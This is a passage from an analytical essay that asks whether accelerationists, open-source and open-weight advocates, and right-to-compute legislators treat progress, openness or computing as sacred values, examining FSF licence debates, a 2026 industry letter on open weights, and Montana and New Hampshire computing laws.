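He arrives at such high risk tolerances partly by counting only people alive now. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he describes this as one part of a more plausible moral view, and agrees with a commenter that people also care about things his calculation omits, such as their children's happiness. Someone who also counted everyone who might live later would accept far less risk. Still, his paper shows that someone can favour moving fast, and be undeterred by a 10 per cent risk of extinction, without treating progress as sacred, because he says what would make him wait. Verdon and Andreessen don't do this in their founding texts.

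### What accelerationists argue in 2026

Accelerationists still use the old arguments. In January 2026 a16z reposted a 2023 conversation between Horowitz and Andreessen about the manifesto. When Verdon debated Buterin, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summed up e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". Verdon's own case is more specific than this promoter's slogan, which taken literally would leave nothing to weigh progress against. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he argues that broad and competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or any technical design can concentrate it. Accelerationists have also answered the extinction argument in terms of risk to humanity. In *The Accelerationists* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention with Verdon and the investor Reid Hoffman, the case for speed is that AI adds some new dangers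 but lowers the total risk because it helps against other threats.

Opponents of a pause now mostly make testable claims. Improve the News' *Anthropic Urges AI Labs to Pause Frontier Development*, a digest of arguments from both sides, reports their view that experience with real AI systems has already disproved the premises of the doomsday case, and that people can only develop defences against misuse by working with the technology. On jobs, George (2026), writing for a16z in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, argues that pessimists wrongly assume a fixed amount of work. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, comes closer to arguing from principle. He says he warned a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics, an exchange he and colleagues discussed on a podcast in February 2026. Even this may be a practical warning about how far such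 rules would reach.

Because these objections are specific, someone could remove them one at a time, as in the organ market research. A proposed pause could last one year, require inspections in every country that has advanced AI, exempt medical research, and preserve access for researchers working on defences. Verdon could still reasonably doubt that governments would keep to these terms or give up their new powers afterwards. But if he rejected the pause even on the assumption that governments would do both, and that it would prevent more deaths than it caused, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could not explain his refusal.

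## Do open-source advocates refuse to trade openness away?

Openness is a better candidate for a sacred value than progress because some of its defenders have a written rule to which they allow no exceptions. The rule is much older than today's AI. Kelkar (2026) recounts in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that in the first decades of computing, people who bought a computer often also got its programs' source code, the text that programmers write and can alter. Companies later began to withhold it. In response, Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the GNU Project in 1983 to write an operating system that its users would control. Two years later he founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF).

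By "free" Stallman means liberty, and a free program may cost money. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* requires that users have four freedoms:

- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0);
- to study how it works and change it (freedom 1);
- to pass on copies (freedom 2);
- to pass on their own modified versions (freedom 3).

The GNU Project's definition of free software first listed three freedoms. The project later added the freedom to run a program, which it considered more basic than the others, and numbered it zero to avoid renumbering them.

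The GNU Project calls a program without these freedoms "an instrument of unjust power", because its developer controls the program and the program controls its users. It recognises that some nonfree programs fall further short than others, but considers them "all equally unethical". This resembles the view that felling one acre of old forest is as bad as felling five. The project does accept small burdens, such as a licence requiring people who change a program to rename their version, as long as this doesn't really hamper them.

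In 1998 a group of programmers founded the Open Source Initiative to promote much the same software under a name they thought would appeal more to business. Its Open Source Definition sets ten conditions for a licence. The fifth forbids discrimination against any person or group, and the sixth forbids restrictions on any field of use, such as business or genetic research. In its notes on the sixth condition, the Initiative gives a practical reason, saying that it wants commercial users to join the community.

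### A licence that forbids torture

Suppose a programmer adds a sentence to a licence forbidding use of the program for torture. Hardly any user would lose anything they wanted, and the sentence might do some good. If openness were an ordinary preference, advocates could easily accept this exchange, but both definitions rule it out. The ban on use restrictions is therefore the movement's clearest candidate for a refused trade-off.

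Stallman (2012), in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, starts with practical objections to licences that restrict how a program is used. Courts enforce software licences, so a state that tortures people will ignore a clause against torture, and its courts will dismiss any lawsuit on grounds of national security. Clauses against private activities, such as one that the animal rights group PETA proposed against causing pain to animals, might have no force under copyright law. If they did, he thinks that would be dangerous, because books could then carry conditions on how readers may use the information in them.

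Stallman would object even if courts enforced such clauses, because people disagree about ethics. He supports medical experiments on animals and is not a pacifist, so he would oppose some of the restrictions that other programmers want. If everyone added their own, users would have to check the licences of hundreds of components before each task, and he expects that most people would give up and use proprietary software. If a system has 500 components and one developer in a hundred adds a restriction, the chance that a user meets none is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent.

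Stallman's objections up to this point could be answered, for example by proposing a single standard clause against torture that every project adopts. But he also calls use restrictions "worse than ineffective" because he thinks they are wrong, since developers should not have such power over what users do. He compares software to a pen. Someone may use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, but he argues that the company that sold it still must not control what its customers write. No evidence about the effects of a clause would answer this objection, so his position resembles that of the people in Tetlock's organ market study who remained opposed after the researchers had dealt with their stated complaints.

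Stallman accepts limits on what people do with software. He thinks laws against fraud are right and that a free licence should not protect a fraudster. He also says developers may leave out any feature they think people would misuse. He refuses only to let developers police users through the licence. Because he wants the state to stop torturers by other means, he never has to say that a little software freedom matters more than a person's suffering. The refusal also sacrifices little in most cases, since a licence can do little where the courts can't or won't act. It sacrifices more when a use is harmful but legal, as some uses of AI have been, because then the licence might be the only rule against it.

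### The dispute over "responsible" AI licences

In 2022 BigScience, a large collaboration of volunteer researchers, released BLOOM, a language model that anyone could download. Its licence was the first OpenRAIL, short for "open responsible AI licence". It let people use, alter and share the model free of charge, but banned certain uses and required anyone who shared a modified version to apply the same restrictions. An account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the licences as an attempt to balance open access with responsible use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that the share of models with such licences rose from almost nothing to over 20 per cent in the 18 months from mid-2022, partly because major developers adopted them.

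Many people who release models openly are willing to trade some freedom of use for safety. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* treats this as new for the movement, because people now regard responsible use as a norm equal in importance to sharing. It also criticises people who write licences that restrict use for caring more about enforcing good behaviour than about openness, which they take for granted.

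The FSF rejected the licences outright in April 2026. Its summary, which wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, calls any licence that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". A licence can be nonfree by definition, but whether it is unethical would normally depend at least partly on what it does. Someone who accepts the FSF's statement can call these licences unethical without finding out whether their restrictions, such as a ban on crime prediction software, have ever protected anyone.

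In the extracts in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the FSF also argues from practical results. It says a developer can use a responsible AI licence and still withhold the training data and source code, so the licence makes a system that users cannot control look ethical. It adds that restrictions keep people from using a program for the common good, and that more free software would make it likelier that people build tools without moral dangers. *New Tools are Needed* gives the FSF some support. It cites an argument that the lack of standard terms in such licences can lead to confusion, much as Stallman predicted, and calls for more research on how well the licences work.

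Several Slashdot readers accused the FSF of inconsistency because it favours restrictions of its own. It recommends "copyleft" licences, which forbid anyone who passes on a program from taking away the next user's freedoms. The GNU Project replies that this rule protects the four freedoms. That position is coherent, but it means the FSF will limit freedom to protect freedom and not to prevent surveillance. Another reader objected that governments can put AI on armed drones and abuse private data on a scale that cannot be undone, so absolute software freedom may do terrible harm in their hands. Stallman answers that such governments would ignore the licence anyway, which is a reason to doubt that licence restrictions would work but doesn't address the harm the reader feared.

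The FSF has made at least one exception for AI. FOSS Force, a news site about free software, reports that the FSF considers a machine learning system free only if users also have the four freedoms over all its training data. But the FSF grants that some developers may have valid moral reasons to withhold the data, as with personal medical records. It would still call such a system nonfree, though it thinks people could be excused for using one for something vital, such as diagnosing disease. Psychologists would expect this exception even from people who hold software freedom sacred, because weighing it against patients' privacy and health is close to a tragic trade-off.

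The FSF was less flexible about an AI "kill switch". In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a study of whether the state should require companies to build an emergency shut-off into their most advanced models. Greg Farough, the FSF's campaigns manager, objected to letting the companies control the switch, but not to the switch itself, since control over one's technology is part of software freedom. He also said that people could not trust even a well-meaning independent organisation to verify it. *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (Hall, 2026) takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to activate the switch. Such a switch could stop a model that had escaped its user's control, but not a user who wanted the model to cause harm. Farough's reason is partly practical, as he fears the precedent, but he names no danger great enough to justify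 giving the switch to somebody else.

Of the four freedoms, the Open Source Initiative has compromised on the freedom to study but not on the freedom to use. Its standard for open source AI requires developers to publish the weights, the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how they built it. The FSF demands the data itself. Accepting an account is a concession, because nobody can fully study a model without seeing its training data, but developers often have no legal right to publish that data. The standard still requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission.

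The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) calls the four freedoms "the core tenets" of the movement. It then supports them with results, including an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, and a study in which researchers used the open model Olmo to observe how a model memorises and forgets. According to the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, some engineers consider it heresy to call a model open source when only its weights are public. However, this is a dispute over a label, like organic farmers' strictness about theirs, and doesn't show that these engineers would refuse to trade openness away.

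### The letter of July 2026

The largest public defence of openness in 2026 came from companies, whose arguments differ from the FSF's. American officials had been uneasy about open models since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2 in June 2026, which came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead (Forlini 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). American companies knew that the government might act, because in June it had in effect forced Anthropic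 to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on security grounds.

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia's copy lists 25 signatories, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. The copy on Microsoft's site listed more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban on open models over safety, though the letter never mentions China.

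Almost all of the letter's arguments are about results. Open weights let a hospital or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for simple tasks. They create competition among developers and among sellers of chips and cloud services. Customers can keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, whereas a closed model can fail in ways nobody outside the company detects. The letter also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and asks lawmakers to address unlawful copying with narrower rules.

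The letter then concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because their developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Someone who held openness sacred might find it hard to sign a letter that says this. The letter argues that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models have their own dangers. Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers is disputed, but this is a claim about consequences, which evidence could refute.

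The wording also leaves room for restrictions. The signatories ask lawmakers to avoid "premature" limits on open models, which implies that some limits might be timely, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This condition is vague, because they don't say how much harm would be enough or what should happen afterwards. It is also hard to reconcile with their admission about control, because by the time a model has demonstrably done harm, people all over the world may have copies of it.

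The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author worries about extinction from AI, gives a better defence of waiting than the letter does. Its post *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) predicts that the first serious crimes committed with open models will be limited in scale, and that governments will then react quickly and probably ban the models. On that view, society can safely wait to see how dangerous open models are. The argument depends on small disasters coming before large ones, and the author admits that AI might improve so fast that the small ones never come.

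Rejecting a ban is poor evidence of a sacred value, since people who worry about open models reject it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban protectionist and ineffective in a statement published three days after the letter. He wanted stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed, along with limits on chip exports to China and on distillation by Chinese companies. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) argues that the country needs both kinds of model. It would be more revealing to know whether the signatories would accept a test that every model must pass before release, and that some open models would fail. The letter praises testing as a benefit of openness, but it doesn't address a mandatory test of this kind.

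### Openness as protection from the powerful

Other advocates defend openness because they fear what governments and companies will do without it. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports activists under authoritarian governments, argues this in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), in the *Journal of Democracy*. He imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where employees or spies might steal them and governments can demand them. Running an open model on her own laptop keeps them private. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. Gladstein has worked with dozens of activists, some of whom have used AI assistants to build apps for the families of political prisoners and ways to communicate when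 the internet is down.

Gladstein calls open weights "the only way" for dissidents to use AI safely, and thinks their end would be "a catastrophe for human rights, journalism, and democracy". His language is absolute, but he argues from the need to protect people, and his conclusion would change with the facts. If a company could offer a closed model that was provably private and needed no bank card, much of his case would disappear. His case also doesn't require every model to be open. A dissident needs a model good enough to plan a protest, so a rule that held back only models with rare and dangerous abilities might do her little harm. But Gladstein says that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need, so a limit set too low would hurt the people he works with.

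His case also has lives at stake on both sides. Dissidents may go to prison or die if they lack private AI, and other people may die if criminals have powerful AI that nobody can withdraw. Someone who refuses to restrict open weights because of the danger to dissidents is choosing between some lives and others, rather than between an abstract principle and ordinary goods, so it is reasonable to ask how many people are at risk on each side.

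Vitalik Buterin also worries about concentrated power, and he is the most explicit of these writers about limits. In *I support it only if it's open source* (2025), he considers technologies, such as life extension, that people oppose because only the rich and powerful would have them. He proposes to support them only if they are open source, so that anyone could use them, produce them, check that they do what the seller claims, and repair them if the manufacturer went bankrupt. He grants that this condition might slow progress because it removes many ways of making money. He would accept that loss of speed for the sake of openness, which suggests he does not put progress above everything.

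Buterin lists a few things he would not simply push forward with, including weapons, superintelligent AI and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He says that giving everyone nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality but almost certainly kill billions of people. He also doubts that anyone can be trusted to act as a gatekeeper for dangerous technologies, which is the usual alternative, and cites the Soviet Union, which ran a large biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. He suggests that if people would feel safe with a technology only when access to it is tightly restricted, perhaps nobody should develop it. He also distinguishes openness from permission. For example, scientists could publish everything about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, while laws and treaties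 still stopped individuals from doing it.

Buterin also explains why someone who weighs trade-offs might defend a simple rule with few exceptions. He expects institutions designed to allow the good uses of a technology and block the bad ones to fail in a chaotic world, whereas the public can easily understand a promise that everything happens in the open, and can see when somebody breaks it. From outside, such firmness can be hard to tell from a sacred value, but Buterin's rule has a purpose, and he gives it up where it would defeat that purpose.

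Some people outside the movement also fear concentrated power. The ACLU of Oklahoma, a civil liberties group, argues that open models are good for freedom and democracy. The Astral Codex Ten blogger thinks that open weights could decide whether people enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He describes supporters of open weights as "totally convinced of the righteousness of their cause". That describes moral conviction, but people can be convinced that they are right and still accept exceptions. He is neutral on open weights himself. He doubts that they can last, but would rather wait for that to become clear than spend political capital on an immediate ban.

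Kelkar's history explains how people with such different aims ended up on the same side. He argues that sharing source code was always a means, which free software and open source used for different ends. Stallman wanted to free computer users, but the open-source movement mostly freed developers. Kelkar expects the same problem with open weights, whose supporters now agree on the means but will eventually have to decide whom they want to free. Most of them would then treat openness as a means they could replace, and only a smaller group, centred on the FSF, would treat it as something owed to every user.

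### Does business interest explain it better?

Forlini grants that some of the concern among the companies that signed the letter is probably genuine, but writes that everyone weighing in on the ban has a business interest in preventing it. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models. Its largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips, so users of open models could become its main market. Gladstein says Nvidia has also bought Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Replit builds its services on other companies' models, so it gains from cheap ones. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure", which he said everyone would welcome.

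Self-interest explains well why the letter emphasises cost and competition and defends distillation, which lets companies build cheaper models from expensive ones. It explains OpenAI's signature less well, because OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models and competes with the free ones. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. That is plausible, but if self-interest can explain the signatures of companies that gain from open models and of companies that lose customers to them, a signature alone can't show whether a company acted out of self-interest. A company's behaviour once openness stops being profitable would be better evidence.

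Meta comes closest to such a test. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which argued that open release was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. He openly gave business reasons too. Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's platform as it had on Apple's. Even then, Meta's Llama models were not open source by the Initiative's definition. Their licence banned a list of uses and required the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission, which breaks the definition's rules on fields of use and discrimination.

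A year later, as Meta was spending heavily on a new laboratory to build superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In July 2026 Meta was among the first signatories of the letter in favour of open weights. A company that treated openness as sacred would not have moved back and forth like this. But Meta was not purely opportunistic, because Zuckerberg had said in an April 2024 interview that it would stop releasing its models if changes in their abilities made release irresponsible. He may have been keeping to that condition, or he may have found it convenient once Meta had more to lose. In either case, Meta treats openness as a policy to adopt when the reasons favour it.

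Meta is not alone in praising openness while being cautious about its best models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises two firms for citing uncertain risks to justify a lasting gap between the models they release and the ones they keep. It proposes "openness by default", with attention to the risks. A default allows exceptions for good enough reasons, so even this argument against precaution does not call for an absolute rule. Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the letter, sets an even looser standard. Its *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* says open-source software must give people the four freedoms "with relatively little restriction", whereas the Open Source Initiative says "without restriction".

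Profit explains much less about the FSF. It sells no chips or cloud services, and its winter appeal in the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) aims to raise $400,000. Its supporters also make small sacrifices for their principle by refusing more convenient software that nearly everyone else uses. Refusals in laboratory studies weaken considerably under a few minutes' questioning, so decades of such behaviour are better evidence than any declaration. The FSF does have another interest in refusing to compromise, because it depends on donations from committed members and could lose them. That would help to explain why its public statements are so strict, but only if the members care about strictness.

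### When a value becomes a selling point

Companies that defend openness because it is profitable may also change how other people value it. *Instrumental Use Erodes Sacred Values* (Ruttan and Nordgren, 2021) reports seven studies, with 2,785 participants, of values such as environmental protection, patriotism and diversity. In six of the studies, participants who saw someone use a sacred value for gain then held it less sacred. In two studies they were less willing to donate to a related cause, and in the last they resisted trade-offs less.

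Ruttan (2021) describes some of the studies in a blog post. In one, people who read a "Happy Earth Day" message from NASCAR, the American stock car racing organisation, afterwards had less respect for Earth Day than people who read a similar message from a conservation group. In another, people who read a made-up report that many organisations were running environmental campaigns for profit became less likely to give to an environmental cause.

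This is surprising given the peace deal experiments, in which offers of money made people defend their sacred values more fiercely. Ruttan and Nordgren explain the difference in two ways. Seeing others use a value for profit changes what people consider a normal way to treat it. Using a value for profit also provokes less outrage than offering to buy it, so people don't defend it. For example, people who read that open weights will lower a factory's costs don't take this as an insult to Stallman's ideals.

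Ruttan and Nordgren didn't study openness, and their participants saw brief messages from organisations they had no particular tie to. If the effect carries over, the letter of July 2026 may have made openness both more popular and less sacred. A student who first learns about open weights as a way to cut costs and win a race with China learns reasons for openness that could stop being true. If closed models became cheaper, or if the best open ones kept coming from China, those reasons would count against openness.

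The history of the two movements fits this prediction. The Open Source Initiative started from the business case in 1998 and has since accepted a description of the training data in place of the data itself. The FSF kept to the language of justice and still asks for everything, including the data. However, the business case may have attracted people who were already inclined to compromise, and the Initiative has not compromised at all on the freedom to use software for any purpose.

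Ruttan doesn't think companies always have this effect. In an interview for Ethical Systems' *The Psychological Cost of Companies Sounding Ethical for Money*, she pointed to the clothing company Patagonia, which tells customers not to buy new jackets and repairs their old ones for free. She agreed that people might not lose respect for a value if they saw a company give something up for it. An AI company could make a similar sacrifice by publishing the weights of a model it could have sold at a high price, and continuing to publish weights after a competitor had used them to take its customers.

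## Is the right to compute meant to be absolute?

Unlike a manifesto writer, people who draft a law have to decide what happens when the state has a good reason to break the rule. Right-to-compute campaigners have drafted several laws, so they have put in writing which exceptions they would accept and why. The one that passed is Montana's. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, introduced it as Senate Bill 212, and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) records votes of 50 to 0 in the Senate and 61 to 38 in the House.

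### What a Montana regulator has to show

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) treats the freedom to compute as fundamental and derives it from two rights in the state constitution, those to property and free expression. It protects people who own or use computing resources, a term it defines broadly enough to cover both a pocket calculator and a data centre. Government may restrict private ownership or lawful use of these resources only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

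Lawyers call a test of this kind strict scrutiny, and American courts apply it to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Courts normally uphold an economic regulation unless the challenger shows that the legislature could not have had a sensible reason for it. Under strict scrutiny, the government has to prove that the law is justified. It usually loses, but in 2015 the US Supreme Court let Florida forbid candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign money, although the rule restricted political speech.

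A Montana regulator would go through four steps:

1. Check whether the act applies. It covers state and local measures, including permits, that restrict the common or intended use of computing resources by their owner. It protects only lawful purposes.
2. Name an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public".
3. Show that the restriction is necessary, which means that nothing less restrictive would do.
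4. Draft the rule so that it affects no more people or activities than its purpose requires.

Lawmakers gave four examples of a compelling interest: making sure AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy, tackling fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances that data centre buildings cause. The list is open, so a court could accept others.

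The act also puts one duty on private operators. If an AI system helps to make "consequential" decisions in controlling critical infrastructure, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The operator may write it after the system is already running, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The bill that the Montana Legislature first considered would have required operators to be able to switch the AI off and return to human control, and to have a tested fallback plan. Lawmakers dropped these requirements before the final vote. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, still describe the leading laws and proposals, including Montana's, as requiring human oversight, but the final text of Montana's act has no such requirement.

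### A rule for large computing clusters

Suppose a Montana agency required the owner of any computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second to report its location, its size and who uses it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set up federal reporting with a similar threshold.

The agency might argue that the act doesn't apply, because an owner who has filled in a form can use the cluster as before. The owner would answer that the act covers any "condition" on use, and that a fine for running an unreported cluster is a condition. A court could decide either way. If owners had to wait for approval before turning on their machines, the rule would be a permit requirement and the act would clearly apply.

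The agency would then need a serious enough purpose. Preventing an attack on the power grid would probably qualify, but curiosity about the local data centre industry would not. The lawmakers noted in the preamble that technology industry leaders fear some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety".

The agency would find necessity the hardest thing to prove. A cluster of this size draws tens of megawatts, so the electricity company already knows where it is, and a judge might wonder why the agency didn't ask the company. The agency could reply that an electricity bill doesn't show who is renting the machines or whether they are training an AI model. That is a good reply if the agency also has evidence that unknown users of large clusters are a danger.

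The agency has a strong case on tailoring because the threshold exempts every household and school and nearly every business. Demanding a list of every program the owner ran, or publishing the answers, would weaken that case. A carefully drafted rule could survive, especially if a hidden cluster had already caused harm. If the agency had only a forecast of harm, it would probably lose.

### Heavy weight or infinite weight?

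If Montana had given the right infinite weight, the agency in the example would lose whatever its reasons. Instead it can win if its reasons are good enough, so the act allows a trade-off, though one weighted heavily toward one side. Supporters also write exceptions into their own proposals and defend them in public, which is evidence against their treating the right as a sacred value. In *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute* (2026), Jake Morabito of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) told New Hampshire lawmakers that such a law is not a "blank check". Elsewhere he quotes the economist Thomas Sowell's line that there are "only trade-offs". He uses it to argue against broad AI rules, so it concedes little, but it would be an odd line to choose for someone who thought the right beyond comparison with other goods.

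A better argument for the sacred-value reading is that the act lets the state restrict computing only to protect the public, and never merely to save money, however much it would save. This resembles the distinction between taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against money, and tragic ones, which set it against another sacred value. But the details of the act fit this reading badly. The state may restrict computing to stop a nuisance from a data centre, which can include noise, and few people would treat a quiet night's sleep as sacred. The original bill also required a compelling interest to concern "public health or safety". Lawmakers removed that phrase, which gave the state more reasons to restrict computing.

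How absolute the right is in practice will depend on what courts accept as proof. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) advises lawmakers to concentrate on "tangible, proven threats" and not on hypothetical fears or science fiction. If judges understood "demonstrably necessary" in that way, a state could act against fraud, which happens every day, but never against a catastrophe that has not happened yet. For the dangers that most worry the AI risk camp, the right would be close to absolute. But the wording doesn't force judges to read it so strictly. Engineers can demonstrate that a dam needs a spillway without waiting for a flood, and an agency might use tests of a dangerous model to demonstrate that a restriction is necessary.

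### "Shall not be infringed"

The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR 6* (2025), a constitutional amendment proposed by Representative Keith Ammon and two colleagues, came closer to an absolute right. Under it, the right of individuals to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources" would "not be infringed". The sentence has no exception for fraud, public safety or anything else. Read alone, it is the legal equivalent of the survey answer that no benefit could justify the harm.

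The next sentence forbids discriminatory rates, restrictions or limitations that "unreasonably burden" the right. This could be an extra protection or a hint that reasonable burdens are allowed. Even without it, judges would probably have found room for exceptions. The Second Amendment protects gun ownership with the same four words, "shall not be infringed", and in 2024 the Supreme Court still upheld a ban on guns for people under domestic violence restraining orders. Absolute wording in a constitution is therefore weak evidence that its drafters expected no exceptions, although it does show that they wanted the right to sound absolute. At least one supporter wanted something milder. In a letter to the committee, *CACR6 (Right to Compute)*, a data scientist cited the benefits of computing for health care and education and asked for access without "undue restriction".

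The amendment never reached the voters. The New Hampshire General Court records that the House judiciary committee opposed it 17 to 0 and that the House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026. Ammon's second attempt, HB 1124, entered the House the same day. It is an ordinary bill that uses Montana's test and four examples, and it adds privacy to the rights on which it bases the right to compute.

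Ammon defends the weaker version on principle, though he may have moved to it only because it had a better chance. *'Right to Compute' Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*, in Business NH Magazine, quotes an email in which he compares logic gates, the simplest components of a computer, to the letters of the alphabet. He argues that government may not forbid a combination of either unless it can show a compelling interest. The comparison supports a strong right with exceptions, because free speech has exceptions too. It is less convincing as a guide to how large the exceptions should be, since a program can shut down a hospital's computers by itself, while a dangerous sentence usually does harm only when somebody acts on it.

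HB 1124 got further than the amendment but also failed. A House committee backed it 15 to 0, and the House passed it on 11 March 2026. On 14 May the Senate sent it to "interim study", and Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026) lists it as not having become law.

### How the idea spreads

ALEC brings together conservative state legislators and private companies, and publishes model bills that members can introduce in their own states. It adopted a model *Right to Compute Act* in August 2025, four months after Montana's became law, and Morabito credits Montana with helping to inspire it. The model has the same legal test as Montana's law, the same four examples and much of the same preamble, including the passage about high risk, but it leaves out the operator's duty to write a risk management policy. A state that copied the model would let government demand such a policy, but the act itself would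 not require one.

Ohio's bill, HB 392, keeps that duty but changes who must obey it. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* applies the ban on restrictions to state agencies and local governments, and expressly excludes the legislature from its definition of a state agency. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026. The full House had not passed it by August, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. South Carolina also has a bill, and one in Idaho failed in committee. Barkley and Chinault list Montana's law as the only one of its kind enacted by a state, and no other state appears to have followed since.

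Legislators who held computing sacred would be unlikely to leave themselves free to restrict it. Ohio's sponsors seem to think that the legislature should make the rules and that no one below it can be trusted to do so.

### Does the state or the citizen need the protection?

Supporters focus mainly on the burden of proof. The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026), from the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity, praises the bill for making government prove that it has a legitimate reason to regulate computing, and says the law would attract investors. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute argues that a computer, like an abacus, amplifies human thought, so the freedom to use one extends rights people already have and is not a privilege for government to grant. Although this sounds like a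 sacred value, Barkley says regulation "is still possible" when the reason is good enough. He wants the state to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict the tools.

The obvious reply is that laws against harmful conduct mostly work after the harm is done. A threshold based on computing power is a crude measure of danger, but the state can apply it in advance, and it leaves small users alone. Barkley and Chinault imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without approval. They concede that the thresholds in California's SB 1047, one of the proposals they criticise, were meant only for the largest developers, but say they worry about the precedent. That worry is reasonable if the threshold stays fixed. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a machine at the threshold would cost a sixteenth as much after ten years, and many more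 people would own one. A legislature can avoid covering them by raising the threshold as prices fall.

Critics suspect that right-to-compute bills mainly benefit companies. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that the bills appeared just as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others were investing billions in data centres, and reports a warning that they would limit what states and cities can do about AI projects. The bills' legal form adds to the suspicion. A legislature can repeal or override an ordinary statute, so the right is strongest against cities, counties and agencies, which are often the bodies that residents turn to when a data centre arrives. In the week that New Hampshire's House passed HB 1124, it also rejected a one-year moratorium on new data centres and a special electricity rate for very large users.

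Supporters can reply that neighbours may still sue for nuisance, and that a company wanting to run its data centres without restriction would have had no reason to ask for that exception. The exception concedes little, however, since property owners can generally sue over nuisances anyway. A higher electricity price for all large users might not count as a restriction on computing. Morabito adds that complicated AI rules are hardest on small and medium-sized businesses, and the Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026) argues that the bill would give innovators a way to seek redress against burdensome rules.

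That last answer is weaker than it looks for a person with a home server. Montana's act has no section on who may sue, what a successful challenger would receive or who pays the lawyers, and strict scrutiny cases are expensive. A data centre developer fighting a county ordinance can afford one, while a hobbyist would probably need a campaign group to pay. Who first invokes the act in court will be better evidence of whom it protects than its sponsors' or critics' predictions.

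## Is the anger at critics moral outrage?

AI optimists often speak harshly of their critics, but so do most people in politics. Tetlock and colleagues define moral outrage as anger and contempt combined with a harsh judgement of character and a wish to punish, and it can extend to bystanders. Anger alone is poor evidence of moral outrage. In one study reported in *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust on Moral Outrage and Judgments*, anger at sexual assault and at people who picket funerals predicted moral outrage only among participants who also felt at least moderate disgust.

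Ordinary political anger can be as loud as moral outrage. A shopkeeper who thinks a new parking charge will ruin her may call the council greedy and stupid. But she will calm down if the council exempts her street, and she won't fall out with a neighbour who has no opinion on parking.

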